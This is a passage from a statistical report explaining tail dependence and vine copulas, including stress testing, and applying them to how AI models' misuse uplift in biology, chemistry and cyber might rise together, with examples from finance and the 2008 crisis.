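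If an analyst raises both thresholds so that passing each one becomes ten times rarer, the joint event becomes about 10^(1/η) times rarer. That is 100 times if η is 1/2 and 10 times if η is 1. For a Gaussian copula with correlation ρ, η is (1 + ρ)/2. A tau of 0.5 corresponds to a ρ of 0.71 and an η of 0.85, so the joint event should become about 15 times rarer. The exact figure is 16.5 when the thresholds move from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile, and the difference comes from L. *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence* (Leonelli and Gamerman, 2026) compares common families and lists an η of 1/2 for the Frank copula. Its joint extremes therefore become rarer as fast as independent ones, even though it links ordinary values strongly.

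Neither coefficient is sufficient alone. η is 1 for every pair with a positive λ, so it cannot distinguish a λ of 0.1 from one of 0.7, while λ is zero for every pair with η below 1 and so cannot distinguish the Gaussian copula from the Frank. *A geometric investigation into the tail dependence of vine copulas* (Simpson, Wadsworth and Tawn, 2020) uses both for this reason. It calls η the "coefficient of tail dependence", a name easily confused with that of λ.

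### Four families of pair copula

The table gives the formulas for four families and the parameters that produce a tau of 0.5. At that value, if one of two AI models gives more biology uplift, there is a 75% chance that it also gives more cyber uplift.

| Family | Kendall's tau | λ | Parameters for tau = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | (2/π) arcsin ρ | 0 if ρ is below 1 | ρ = 0.71 |
| Student's t | (2/π) arcsin ρ | 2 P(T > √((ν + 1)(1 - ρ)/(1 + ρ))) | ρ = 0.71, ν = 4 (chosen) |
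| Gumbel | 1 - 1/θ | 2 - 2^(1/θ) | θ = 2 |
| Turned Clayton | θ/(θ + 2) | 2^(-1/θ) | θ = 2 |

In the second row, T has a t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. Tau determines ρ but not ν, so the analyst has to choose or estimate ν separately.

The Gaussian copula takes two Gaussian quantities with correlation ρ and converts each to its percentile:

C(u, v) = Φρ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v)),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a percentile into a Gaussian value and Φρ is the joint Gaussian distribution. Its λ is zero because high values pull each other up only part of the way. If the first quantity equals z, the second has an average of ρz and a fixed spread of √(1 - ρ²). To reach z as well, it has to make up a gap of (1 - ρ)z, which grows with z. With ρ at 0.71, the gap is 0.96 standard deviations at the 99th percentile and 1.28 at the 99.9th.

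Student's t copula multiplies the same two Gaussian quantities by one random factor, which is occasionally very large. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) starts from this construction. A large factor makes both quantities extreme at once, which is why λ is positive even when ρ is zero. Large factors become rarer as the degrees of freedom ν increase. With ρ at 0.71, λ falls from 0.40 at ν = 4 to 0.20 at ν = 10, and it approaches zero as ν grows and the copula approaches the Gaussian.

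The t copula is symmetric, so it links extremely low values as tightly as extremely high ones. *Conditional copula simulation for systemic risk stress testing* (Brechmann, Hendrich and Czado, 2013) contrasts it with families such as the Gumbel and Clayton, which can treat the two ends differently. Many weak models may give almost no uplift in any domain, and fitting a symmetric copula would let their behaviour influence the estimate for the most dangerous models.

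The Gumbel copula links high extremes but has no tail dependence at the low end. Its formula is

C(u, v) = exp(-[(-ln u)^θ + (-ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)), with θ at least 1.

Setting v = u reduces the copula to u^k, where k = 2^(1/θ). Near u = 1, this is approximately 1 - k(1 - u), and substituting that into the definition of λ gives 2 - k.

The ordinary Clayton copula links low extremes. To make it link high ones, the analyst replaces each percentile with 1 minus that percentile, which turns the copula round. Tibiletti, Farinelli and Dal Moro (2026), in *Explicit Finite-Sum Tail Risk Measures for Hierarchical Market-Credit Copula Aggregation*, use this version to add up market and credit losses. Its joint exceedance probability is

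P(U1 > u and U2 > v) = [(1 - u)^(-θ) + (1 - v)^(-θ) - 1]^(-1/θ).

The direction of the Clayton copula matters a great deal. When both versions have a tau of 0.5, the chance that the second quantity passes its 99th percentile, given that the first has passed its own, is 3% under the ordinary Clayton and 71% under the rotated one.

### One tau, very different extremes

The next table shows P(U2 > u | U1 > u) at several percentiles. Every copula except the independence copula has a tau of 0.5.

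| Copula | 90th | 95th | 99th | 99.9th | Limit (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Frank | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0 |
| t, 4 degrees of freedom | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Gumbel | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Turned Clayton | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

At the 90th percentile, the Gaussian and t copulas give similar figures. At the 99.9th, the t gives about two and a half times the Gaussian figure, and the turned Clayton gives more than four times. The probability that a model passes the 99.9th percentile in both domains is 1 in 6,000 under the Gaussian, 1 in 1,400 under the turned Clayton, and 1 in a million under independence. Replacing independence with any of the four main families therefore changes the joint probability far more than choosing among them does,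 at least for two domains at this threshold.

Ordinary data barely identify the copula family. Among 100 AI models, the number above the 90th percentile in both domains would average 4.7 under a Gaussian copula, 5.2 under a t, 6.2 under a Gumbel and 7.1 under a rotated Clayton. Chance variation in such small counts easily hides these differences.

Much larger data sets can leave the same doubt. In *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, Malevergne and Sornette tested pairs of assets from 6 currencies, 6 metals and 22 large US stocks. They converted each asset's returns to Gaussian values and checked whether the pairs then followed a joint Gaussian distribution. Most currency and stock pairs were compatible with a Gaussian copula, but the metals mostly weren't. However, a t copula with enough degrees of freedom was also compatible with the pairs that passed.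 They calculated that a Gaussian copula could be missing a λ as high as 0.6 in strongly correlated pairs.

Leonelli and Gamerman calculated the probability that simulated data sets were tail dependent, starting from a prior probability of 25%. They generated each set of 8,000 points from a known copula, so they knew the right answer. The probability was a reasonable 77% for data from a Gumbel copula with a tau of 0.5, but it was 82% for data from a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.9, even though a Gaussian copula's λ is zero. Part of this error comes from the method, which exaggerates tail association in Gaussian data.

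Leonelli and Gamerman conclude that a low probability of tail dependence is reliable evidence against it, while a high one means only that the data cannot rule it out. They got a clear answer for fine particles and ozone in Beijing, which are weakly correlated. With 732 days of measurements, the probability of tail dependence fell to 4%. If biology and cyber uplift are strongly correlated, a clear answer will be harder to get.

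The causes of extreme uplift may offer some guidance where the data do not. Suppose that uplift in each domain is the sum of a general ability, shared across domains, and a domain-specific part. If all the parts are Gaussian, the copula is Gaussian and λ is zero. If the general ability has a much heavier tail than the specific parts, the largest uplifts in both domains come from the same few models and λ is positive. If the specific parts have the heavier tails, perhaps because specialised training data produce the biggest jumps, extremes rarely coincide even when ordinary results are highly correlated. λ therefore depends on whether the most dangerous models will be exceptional across domains or only in particular ones, and a correlation across existing models does not show which.

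### The Gaussian copula in the 2008 crisis

Banks faced a similar choice when they priced collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools many loans and sells the pool in slices. The lowest slice absorbs the first defaults, and the top slice loses money only if a large share of the loans default together, so its value depends heavily on joint extremes. The actuary David Li had proposed a way to calculate them. For two companies, A and B, it combines their one-year default probabilities through a Gaussian copula with a single correlation γ:

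P(A and B default) = Φγ(Φ⁻¹(P(A defaults)), Φ⁻¹(P(B defaults))).

After the crash, critics such as Felix Salmon in *Wired* and Sam Jones in the *Financial Times* blamed this formula for hiding the danger. Embrechts connects their criticism to Masaaki Sibuya's 1960 proof that λ is zero for any Gaussian pair with a correlation below 1. Raising γ makes joint defaults more likely at any given level, but it cannot create tail dependence. This weakness was known before the crash. Embrechts and two colleagues wrote about the pitfalls of correlation in 1999, and he recalls discussing the subject with Li at a conference in New York that March.

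The reply is that inputs and incentives mattered as much as the formula. The formula takes default probabilities as given, and no copula can correct them if they come from unusually good years. For example, if each company has a 1% chance of default and tau is 0.5, the Gaussian copula gives a 0.27% chance that both default. The turned Clayton, which has the strongest tail dependence in the table, raises this to 0.71%. Tripling the default probability to 3% under the Gaussian copula raises it to 1.06%.

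Embrechts quotes the *Financial Times* on how banks turned poor assets into apparently good ones, which then required less capital. A bank that benefits from this has little incentive to look for a copula that makes the assets look riskier.

Both arguments apply to uplift, because a Gaussian copula could understate joint extremes and the marginals are also very uncertain. Two plausible curves for the same laboratory trial differed 67-fold in the probability of a fivefold uplift. That difference is far larger than the one between the Gaussian and rotated Clayton copulas at the 99.9th percentile.

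### What "extreme" means for a success rate

The definition of λ works despite the ceiling on success rates, because bounded quantities have percentiles too. For example, Leonelli and Gamerman estimated a shape parameter ξ of -0.20 for the upper tail of ozone in the Beijing data, which in the generalised Pareto formula means that the tail ends five scale units above the threshold. They converted ozone to percentiles in the same way as the particles, whose tail has no upper limit.

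Malevergne and Sornette state that strictly increasing transformations leave the copula unchanged, so the choice of scale doesn't matter either, as long as it preserves the order. A success rate p therefore has the same copula as its log-odds, ln(p/(1 - p)), which has no upper limit. Uplift in percentage points and uplift as a ratio also share a copula if every model in a domain is compared with the same baseline. Different baselines can reverse the order. For example, raising success from 2% to 10% gives a higher ratio than raising it from 20% to 40%, but a smaller gain in percentage points.

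But a very high percentile may have little practical meaning. Suppose that novices succeed 97% of the time with a model at the 99th percentile and 99% of the time with one at the 99.9th. The second model is ten times rarer but hardly more dangerous. It makes more sense to set the threshold where the danger changes, for example where novices succeed half the time, and then find its percentile. If that is the 95th in both domains, the relevant figures are those for the 95th percentile, which range from 0.40 to 0.71 across the four main families. The limit λ is then useful for choosing a family, but it does not measure dependence at the threshold.

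The threshold may also fall at different percentiles in different domains, whereas λ always uses equal ones. In *Tail dependence of the Gaussian copula revisited*, Furman, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) prove that measures based on equal percentiles capture the Gaussian copula's strongest tail dependence, but warn that such measures can understate tail dependence for other copulas. Unequal thresholds can make the choice of copula family less important. Suppose the threshold is the 99th percentile for biology and the 90th for cyber, again with a tau of 0.5. If a model passes the biology threshold, the chance that it also passes the cyber one is 79% under the Gaussian copula, 96% under the Gumbel and over 99% under the turned Clayton.

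Ties are a more serious problem. If 5% of models reach a 100% success rate, the 99th percentile is also 100%, and no model can exceed it. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) notes that λ may not exist when a marginal distribution has jumps like this. This is already a practical problem in cyber, where an AI coding agent solved every challenge in the RAND set within months of the original trial. Evaluators can add harder tasks or record how long each success took to distinguish the strongest models again. Otherwise, the analyst can define the extreme event as reaching a 100% success rate and estimate its joint probability directly, without taking a limit.

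## Building a vine and running stress scenarios

A pair copula covers only two domains, so estimating the chance of extreme uplift in biology, chemistry and cyber together requires a copula with at least three variables. The standard many-variable copulas are restrictive. *Sampling from Conditional Distributions of Simplified Vines* (Hanebeck, Şahin and colleagues, 2025) notes that the t copula gives every pair the same degrees of freedom. Archimedean copulas, such as the Gumbel, Clayton and Frank, link every pair equally strongly. A vine copula avoids these limits because it is built from pair copulas, and the analyst can choose a different family for each.

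### The three-variable case, step by step

Let variable 1 be an AI model's score on a general capability factor, a single statistical component that accounts for much of the variation in models' scores across many tests. Variable 2 is biology uplift and variable 3 is chemistry uplift. Brechmann and colleagues set out the derivation in three steps, using densities, which measure how much probability lies near a point.

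1. **Split the joint density.** Any joint density is a chain of conditional ones, where the vertical bar means "given":

   f(x1, x2, x3) = f1(x1) × f(x2 | x1) × f(x3 | x1, x2).

2. **Replace the second factor.** In terms of densities, Sklar's theorem for two variables is f(x1, x2) = c12(F1(x1), F2(x2)) × f1(x1) × f2(x2), where c12 is the density of the copula C12. Dividing by f1(x1) gives

   f(x2 | x1) = c12(F1(x1), F2(x2)) × f2(x2).

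3. **Replace the third factor.** The same theorem holds among models that share the same capability x1, so

   f(x3 | x1, x2) = c23|1(F(x2 | x1), F(x3 | x1)) × f(x3 | x1),

   and f(x3 | x1) equals c13(F1(x1), F3(x3)) × f3(x3), by the argument of step 2.

Multiplying the pieces together gives the vine:

f(x1, x2, x3) = f1 × f2 × f3 × c12 × c13 × c23|1.

The first three factors are the marginals. The next two link capability to each domain, and the last links biology to chemistry among equally capable models.

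The inputs to c23|1 are conditional percentiles. F(x2 | x1) is the share of equally capable models that give no more biology uplift than x2. It comes from the pair copula that the analyst has already chosen:

F(x2 | x1) = ∂C12(u1, u2)/∂u1, with u1 = F1(x1) and u2 = F2(x2).

The derivative works because C12(u1, u2) is the share of models at or below both percentiles. Raising u1 slightly adds a thin slice of models with almost identical capability, and the slope is the fraction of that slice with biology uplift at or below u2. For a Gaussian pair copula with correlation ρ, the formula is

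F(x2 | x1) = Φ((Φ⁻¹(u2) - ρΦ⁻¹(u1)) / √(1 - ρ²)).

Suppose a model is at the 90th percentile for both capability and biology uplift, and the link is Gaussian with a Kendall's tau of 0.5, so ρ is 0.71. The formula gives 0.70, which means the model has more biology uplift than 70% of equally capable models, compared with 90% of all models. Most of its lead therefore comes from its general capability. A model of median capability with the same biology uplift would be at about the 97th percentile among equally capable models.

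The copula density c12 is 2.8 at this point, so models near it are 2.8 times as common as they would be if capability and biology uplift were unrelated. If chemistry uplift has the same link to capability, models near the 90th percentile on all three variables are 2.8 × 2.8 × c23|1(0.70, 0.70) times as common as under independence. If biology and chemistry uplift are unrelated among equally capable models, c23|1 is 1 and the product is 7.8. If they have a Gaussian link with a correlation of 0.3, c23|1 is 1.12 and the product is 8.7.

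In principle, c23|1 could change with capability, for example if biology and chemistry were linked only among the strongest models. Nearly all practical vines assume that it doesn't change. This is called the simplifying assumption, and it needs a separate check.

### Trees, stars and paths

With more variables, there are more ways to order the conditioning. A regular vine organizes the conditioning as a sequence of trees, which are diagrams of points joined by lines, without loops. In the first tree, the points are the variables and each line is a pair copula. These lines become the points of the second tree, where a line can join two points only if they share a variable, which is then the one to condition on. For example, the lines "capability–biology" and "capability–chemistry" share capability, so joining them gives "biology–chemistry, given capability". Later trees follow the same rule,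 and each conditions on one more variable than the last.

For d variables, the first tree has d - 1 lines, the second has d - 2, and so on down to one. The total is d(d - 1)/2, the number of pairs, so each pair of variables gets exactly one copula. Four variables need six pair copulas.

In a C-vine, or canonical vine, every tree is a star, with one root node connected to all the others. In a D-vine, or drawable vine, every tree is a path. Simpson and colleagues note that the two shapes coincide for three variables, and that four variables allow only 24 vines, twelve of each shape. A C-vine suits a problem in which one variable plausibly drives the rest, while a D-vine suits variables with a natural order, such as the successive stages of an attack.

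### A four-variable vine for uplift

No published vine covers misuse uplift, so the one below is a proposal. It is a C-vine with general capability as the root, and cyber uplift joins as variable 4. Its density is

f(x1, x2, x3, x4) = f1 f2 f3 f4 × c12 c13 c14 × c23|1 c24|1 × c34|12.

| Pair copula | What it links | Possible meaning |
|---|---|---|
| c12 | Capability and biology | Stronger models help more with biology |
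| c13 | Capability and chemistry | Stronger models help more with chemistry |
| c14 | Capability and cyber | Stronger models help more with cyber attack |
| c23\|1 | Biology and chemistry, among equally capable models | Shared knowledge, such as laboratory technique |
| c24\|1 | Biology and cyber, among equally capable models | Coding skill that also runs biological software, or specialisation, which would make the link negative |
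| c34\|12 | Chemistry and cyber, among models equal in capability and biology uplift | Anything left over, such as a safeguard that covers both |

The last copula is the hardest to interpret and estimate because it describes the dependence that remains after removing two other influences. The order of the domains also affects what the later copulas mean. If cyber came second instead of biology, the last copula would link biology and chemistry among models equal in capability and cyber uplift.

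The simplest version sets all three later copulas to independence, so each of their densities equals 1 and only the first tree remains:

f(x1, x2, x3, x4) = f1 × (c12 f2) × (c13 f3) × (c14 f4).

This is a common-factor model. Once capability is known, the three uplifts are independent, and they rise together across AI models only because they share capability as a cause. Each domain needs only a link to capability, so an analyst can add a fourth domain without estimating how it relates to the other three.

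Domains that are independent given capability are still substantially dependent overall. If all three links are Gaussian with a tau of 0.5, any two domains have a correlation of 0.71² = 0.5, or a tau of one third. The chance that a model passes the 95th percentile in all three domains is then about 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 8,000 for independent domains and 1 in 20 for completely dependent ones in the opening example.

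### Choosing the structure from data

An analyst can use the data to choose the root instead of choosing it on theoretical grounds. According to Nagler, the most common method is one that Dissmann and colleagues published in 2013, which is meant to capture the strongest dependence in the first few trees.

1. Calculate Kendall's tau for every pair of variables.
2. Choose the tree that connects all the variables and has the largest total of absolute taus.
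3. For each line, fit several copula families and keep the best.
4. Use the fitted copulas to calculate conditional percentiles, and repeat the process with these for the next tree, considering only the lines that the rule about shared variables permits.

The usual criterion in step 3 is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, a measure of how well the model fits. A lower AIC means a better balance between fit and simplicity. The independence copula has no parameters, so it can have the lowest AIC when the remaining dependence is weak.

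Brechmann and colleagues used a related method that produces only C-vines. At each stage, the root is the variable with the largest sum of absolute taus to the others. The two methods can give different results, as these invented taus show.

| | Biology | Chemistry | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Biology | | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Chemistry | | | 0.35 |

Capability has the largest sum, 1.55, so the C-vine method makes it the root. Dissmann's method instead selects the path cyber–capability–biology–chemistry, whose three links total 1.65, because chemistry is more strongly associated with biology than with capability. If every pair copula is Gaussian, the choice of vine has no effect, since both vines can produce the same joint Gaussian distribution. With other families, the two vines generally imply different joint extremes.

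The same table shows how to test the common-factor model. With Gaussian links, capability alone would give a tau of 0.30 between biology and chemistry, 0.39 between biology and cyber, and 0.35 between chemistry and cyber. The last two almost match the invented data, but the first is well below the data's 0.55. An analyst could therefore keep capability as the root, add one copula for biology and chemistry, and set the other two later copulas to independence.

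Either method can choose a root that does not cause the other variables. The first three roots in the study by Brechmann and colleagues were Allianz, BNP Paribas and Zurich Insurance. They attribute this largely to their sample, in which 23 of the 38 institutions were European. Similarly, a data set with five biology benchmarks and one cyber benchmark would tend to put a biology benchmark at the root, regardless of what drives uplift.

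### How the pair copulas determine joint extremes

The first tree largely determines whether all the variables in a vine can be extreme together. In *Tail dependence functions and vine copulas*, Joe, Li and Nikoloulopoulos (2010) studied how tail dependence in the pair copulas affects the whole vine. According to Simpson and colleagues, their main result for three variables is that the vine has upper tail dependence if both first-tree copulas have it and the second-tree copula has support on the whole unit square, meaning it rules out no combination of percentiles. In *Extremal Dependence of Copulas*, Li and Wu (2011) extend the analysis to D-vines of any size and say that similar results hold for other vines. They also require continuous copula densities that converge smoothly in the tail, which most copulas in common use have.

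The independence copula has support on the whole square, so the common-factor model can have joint tail dependence without any direct link between domains. If all three capability links are rotated Clayton copulas with a tau of 0.5 (so λ is 0.71), 59% of the AI models with the most extreme biology uplift also have equally extreme cyber uplift, and 46% are equally extreme in both chemistry and cyber. These shares don't shrink as the threshold rises, whereas with Gaussian links they would all fall to zero.

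Li and Wu note that a single tail-independent copula in the first tree removes joint tail dependence from the whole vine. If capability had rotated Clayton links to biology and chemistry but a Gaussian link to cyber, the limiting chance that all four variables are extreme, given that one is, would be zero. Some smaller groups of variables can still be tail dependent. For example, biology and chemistry could be tail dependent even if both had tail-independent links to capability, provided that the copula between them in the second tree was tail dependent and their links to capability weakened at matching rates. This might describe models that developers train specifically on laboratory science, which could be extreme in both domains without being extreme in general capability. The absence of joint tail dependence among all four variables therefore doesn't rule it out among the three uplifts,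 which are what matter for misuse.

When the limit is zero, the coefficient η shows how quickly joint extremes become rarer. Simpson and colleagues calculated η for vines made of Gumbel and inverted Gumbel copulas, of which only the inverted ones lack upper tail dependence. When a three-variable vine has one copula of each kind in its first tree, η for all three variables equals that of the tail-independent copula, even if the second-tree copula is tail dependent. If both first-tree copulas are tail independent and the second-tree copula is tail dependent, the weaker of the first-tree copulas determines η.

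Simpson and colleagues also give formulas for vines in which every pair copula is a turned Gumbel of the same strength. With a tau of 0.5, η is 0.71 for two variables, 0.63 for three and 0.60 for four. Each time the thresholds are raised so that exceeding any one of them becomes ten times rarer, exceeding all of them together becomes about 26 times rarer for two variables, 39 for three and 45 for four. Under independence, it would become 100, 1,000 and 10,000 times rarer. A vine with no tail dependence can therefore still be far from independence at any threshold a government might plan for.

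Vines seem unable to reproduce some patterns. Simpson and colleagues consider three variables, any two of which can be extreme together, but never all three. A vine fails to reproduce this pattern because all three variables can be extreme at once if both first-tree copulas are tail dependent, and if either copula is not, the pair it links cannot be jointly extreme. Released AI models would show this pattern if developers held back every model that gave extreme uplift in all three domains. A vine fitted to released models could then predict triple extremes that the release policy prevents, though it might describe unreleased models better.

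These results apply to the vine the analyst has chosen, and fitting a vine to data is a separate source of error. Nagler warns that a vine fitted to all observations can understate tail dependence because ordinary observations dominate the estimates. Since the first tree controls so much of the joint tail, the analyst should check its links separately against the highest observations.

### Setting one variable to an extreme value

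A natural stress scenario for uplift is to suppose that the next frontier model is at the 99th percentile of general capability and estimate how much it would then help in each domain. Vines rarely have a simple formula for this, so Brechmann and colleagues simulate it. Simulating one model from the four-variable uplift vine takes the following steps.

1. Fix capability at u1 = 0.99.
2. Draw three independent random numbers between 0 and 1, called w2, w3 and w4.
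3. For biology, find the percentile u2 for which F(u2 | u1) = w2. This reverses the conditional percentile formula for c12.
4. For chemistry, reverse c23|1 first, using w3 and the biology draw. The result is chemistry's percentile among equally capable models. Then reverse c13 to get its percentile among all models.
5. For cyber, reverse c34|12, then c24|1, then c14.
6. Convert the three percentiles into uplifts with the marginal distributions, and record which thresholds the model passes.

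Suppose the capability links are Gaussian with a tau of 0.5, biology and chemistry have a correlation of 0.5 among equally capable models, and the other two copulas are independence copulas. If the random numbers are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, the simulated model has more biology uplift than 80% of equally capable models, which puts it at the 98.7th percentile of all models. Because its biology uplift is high, the chemistry draw of 0.60 puts it at the 74th percentile among equally capable models and the 98.2nd percentile overall. The cyber draw of 0.30 puts it at the 90th percentile overall. This simulated model therefore passes the 95th percentile in biology and chemistry but not in cyber. Repeating the simulation thousands of times gives the distribution of uplift under stress.

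The next table gives the exact results for the common-factor model, with capability at its 99th percentile. In every row except the first, each capability link has a tau of 0.5.

| Capability link | Median uplift percentile in each domain | Chance that one domain passes its 95th percentile | Chance that all three do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 50th | 5% | 0.01% |
| Frank | 87th | 24% | 1.4% |
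| Gaussian | 95th | 50% | 12.5% |
| Turned Clayton | 98.7th | 94% | 84% |

The chance of passing all three thresholds ranges from 1.4% to 84%, although the last three rows have the same rank correlation. A stress result presented without the copula family therefore leaves out the most important assumption. Reporting the scenario under at least two families would show how much the result depends on that assumption.

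The gap between families changes as the stress becomes more severe. *Prediction based on conditional distributions of vine copulas* (2018) shows how a chosen quantile, such as the median, behaves under Archimedean copulas as the conditioning variable approaches its maximum. The quantile approaches its own maximum if the copula has upper tail dependence and levels off otherwise. In this example, moving capability from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile raises median uplift from the 98.7th to the 99.87th percentile under the turned Clayton, but only from the 87th to the 88th under the Frank. Under the Gaussian copula, which isn't Archimedean, it rises from the 95th to the 98.6th. If general capability keeps growing beyond the range of the data, using a Frank copula therefore means assuming that uplift, relative to other models, hardly rises with it.

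The later copulas matter less here, but they still change the joint probability. In the Gaussian case, each domain has a 50% chance of passing its threshold. Adding a correlation of 0.5 between biology and chemistry among equally capable models raises the chance of passing all three from 12.5% to 16.7%. If biology and cyber instead have a correlation of -0.5, because developers specialise, the chance falls to 8.3%.

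An analyst may also want to start from a domain instead of capability, for instance when a cyber evaluation comes back first with an extreme result. This takes extra work because a C-vine's variables have a fixed order. Brechmann and colleagues derived an algorithm for C-vines that can fix any single variable. In the uplift vine, it first draws a capability value consistent with the cyber result and then draws the other domains. With Gaussian links and no later copulas, a cyber result at the 99th percentile gives biology a 29% chance of passing its 95th percentile, compared with 50% when capability itself is at its 99th percentile. The chance is lower given the cyber result because a model can also be extreme in cyber for reasons unrelated to biology.

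### A stress test of 38 banks and insurers

Brechmann and colleagues applied the method to 18 banks and 20 insurers. They used the daily price of each company's credit default swap, a contract that pays out if the company defaults, over 1,371 trading days between January 2006 and October 2011. A rising price means investors see default as more likely. They removed patterns over time, such as quiet and turbulent periods, from each series, then converted what was left to percentiles and fitted four copulas.

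| Copula | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 1 | 8,640 | -17,278 |
| Gaussian | 703 | 18,327 | -35,247 |
| Student's t | 704 | 19,916 | -38,424 |
| C-vine | 488 | 20,393 | -39,811 |

The Gaussian copula has one correlation for each of the 703 pairs, and the t copula adds one degrees-of-freedom parameter. The C-vine fitted best. It had 215 fewer parameters than the Gaussian because it used the independence copula for many conditional pairs. Almost half of its pair copulas were neither Gaussian nor t, and three in the first tree were Gumbel copulas, which have upper tail dependence. A more general regular vine did not improve on the C-vine.

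Most of the gain over the Gaussian, however, came from switching to the t copula, which adds one parameter and raised the log-likelihood by 1,589. Moving from the t copula to the vine raised it by a further 477. An analyst with little uplift data should therefore fit a t copula first and check whether a vine improves on it. Since most of the 1,371 days were ordinary, neither gain is direct evidence about the extremes.

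Brechmann and colleagues set each institution in turn to its 99th percentile, meaning a sharp jump in its perceived risk of default, and ran 10,000 simulations of the other 37. They then averaged the percentiles by sector, where 0.50 would mean no effect. Under the C-vine, stress at a US bank moved other US banks to an average of 0.88, European banks to 0.73 and Asia-Pacific banks to 0.63. Stress at a US insurer moved US banks to 0.72 and European banks to 0.67. A stressed bank generally affected the others more than a stressed insurer did, although the differences between individual institutions were small and their simulated ranges largely overlapped.

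The equivalent for uplift would be to set each domain in turn to its 99th percentile and see which one moves the others most. Evaluators could then run that domain's tests first, because an extreme result there would be the most informative about the rest. But an average percentile is a poor summary for misuse, because it could be the same whether all models moved up moderately or a few became extreme, and it doesn't show whether two domains became extreme in the same simulated model. The share of simulations that pass each combination of thresholds shows both.

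The bank study also had far more data than an uplift study could realistically collect, because each trading day gave a joint observation of all 38 institutions.

### Conditioning on several results

Evaluators often have more than one result for a new model. They may have finished the biology and cyber trials and want to know what the results imply for chemistry before paying for a chemistry trial. Most vines have no direct formula for this. The required conditional density involves an integral unless the known and unknown variables happen to be in convenient positions in the trees, and the algorithm by Brechmann and colleagues fixes only one variable.

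Hanebeck and colleagues removed these restrictions. Their method samples from any conditional distribution of any vine built under the simplifying assumption, whichever variables are known. It uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores the possible values of the unknown variables by simulating a moving particle and visits each region in proportion to its probability. In simulations, the sampled densities compared well with the exact ones. They also used the method to predict traits of older maize plants from measurements of younger ones. It takes more computing time than a formula, but it returns the whole distribution of the unknown variables, including prediction intervals and the dependence that remains among those variables.

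The Gaussian common-factor example does have a formula, so it can illustrate the result. If only the cyber trial has finished, with a result at the 99th percentile, chemistry and biology each have a 29% chance of passing their 95th percentiles. If the biology trial also comes back at the 99th percentile, chemistry's chance rises to 45%, because two extreme results are stronger evidence of high general capability than one. An evaluator with a limited budget could use this calculation to decide whether the chemistry trial has become urgent.

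The calculation treats both trial results as exact. Real trial results have wide uncertainty intervals, so the analyst should draw each known uplift from its own uncertainty distribution before each simulation.

### Working backwards from a bad outcome

Reverse stress testing starts from a bad outcome and looks for the scenario most likely to produce it. In Zhou and Nolde (2024), in *Reverse stress testing via multivariate modeling with vine copulas*, the outcome is a loss L of at least ℓ on a portfolio, and the stress scenario is

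m(ℓ) = the x that maximises f(x | L ≥ ℓ),

where x lists the risk factors. They applied this to three currency portfolios from a bank, with 4, 5 and 18 currencies and 3,078 daily observations from 2008 to 2020. Historical data may contain no losses as large as those that worry a bank, so the model has to extrapolate. They chose vines because the currencies had very different kinds of dependence, some with tail dependence and some without.

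For uplift, the bad outcome could be a model that scores above the 95th percentile in all three domains. In the Gaussian common-factor example, half of such models would be above the 99.1st percentile of general capability. If that example were realistic, a government could concentrate its joint evaluations on roughly the top 1% of models by general capability and still expect to catch about half of those that are extreme in every domain.

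Zhou and Nolde's definition is harder to apply to uplift because the most likely value depends on the measurement scale. On a Gaussian scale, the density of capability among models that pass all three thresholds peaks at about the 99.1st percentile. On a percentile scale, it keeps rising up to the 100th. Exchange rates have a natural scale in daily percentage changes, but a general capability score does not. The median is a safer summary because it corresponds to the same model on any scale.

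A single scenario can also leave out a second way of reaching the same outcome. In the five-currency portfolio, large losses sometimes came with a rise in the Canadian dollar series and sometimes with a fall. Zhou and Nolde split the data into two regimes and estimated a scenario for each, because the most likely scenario in the pooled data would have described only one of them. The tau between the Canadian dollar series and losses was 0.79 in the first regime and -0.61 in the second. The second regime occurred mostly between December 2015 and February 2016 and in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

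Extreme joint uplift could also have two routes. The first is a model with exceptional general capability, and the second is a less capable model whose safeguards have failed in every domain at once or that someone has trained further for misuse. The second route would appear in the uplift vine as strong links in the later trees, and a scenario based on capability alone would leave it out. Before describing a typical case, an analyst should therefore check whether the simulated models that pass all three thresholds form one group or two.

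## Finding evidence that uplifts rise together

The ideal data for an uplift vine would come from trials of many AI models in biology, chemistry and cyber, but nobody appears to have run them. An analyst has to rely instead on known causes that affect several domains, benchmark scores for many models, and expert judgement.

### Causes that reach several domains

General capability is the most obvious shared cause, and agent tools are another. A coding agent helps directly with cyberattacks, and GovAI describes similar agents running biological design software. A better agent could therefore raise uplift in both domains, even if the model inside it had learned no new biology.

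Safeguards can link domains much more tightly. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters to block them. If one set of safeguards covers every domain, its failure exposes all of them. Suppose safeguards fail in 5% of models. A model can give extreme uplift only when its safeguards fail, and then it has an independent 50% chance of doing so in each domain. Each domain then has a 2.5% chance of extreme uplift. The chance of extreme uplift in all three domains is 0.05 × 0.5³, or 1 in 160, whereas multiplying the three single-domain chances would give 1 in 64,000.

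A model's capability poorly predicts how well its safeguards hold. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models use dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its general quality. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* compared hazardous biological knowledge with refusal rates and concluded that the two may be independent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass safeguards. The rank correlation between resistance and capability was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. Differences between developers mattered more, accounting for roughly 57% of the variation in jailbreak rankings after adjusting for capability.

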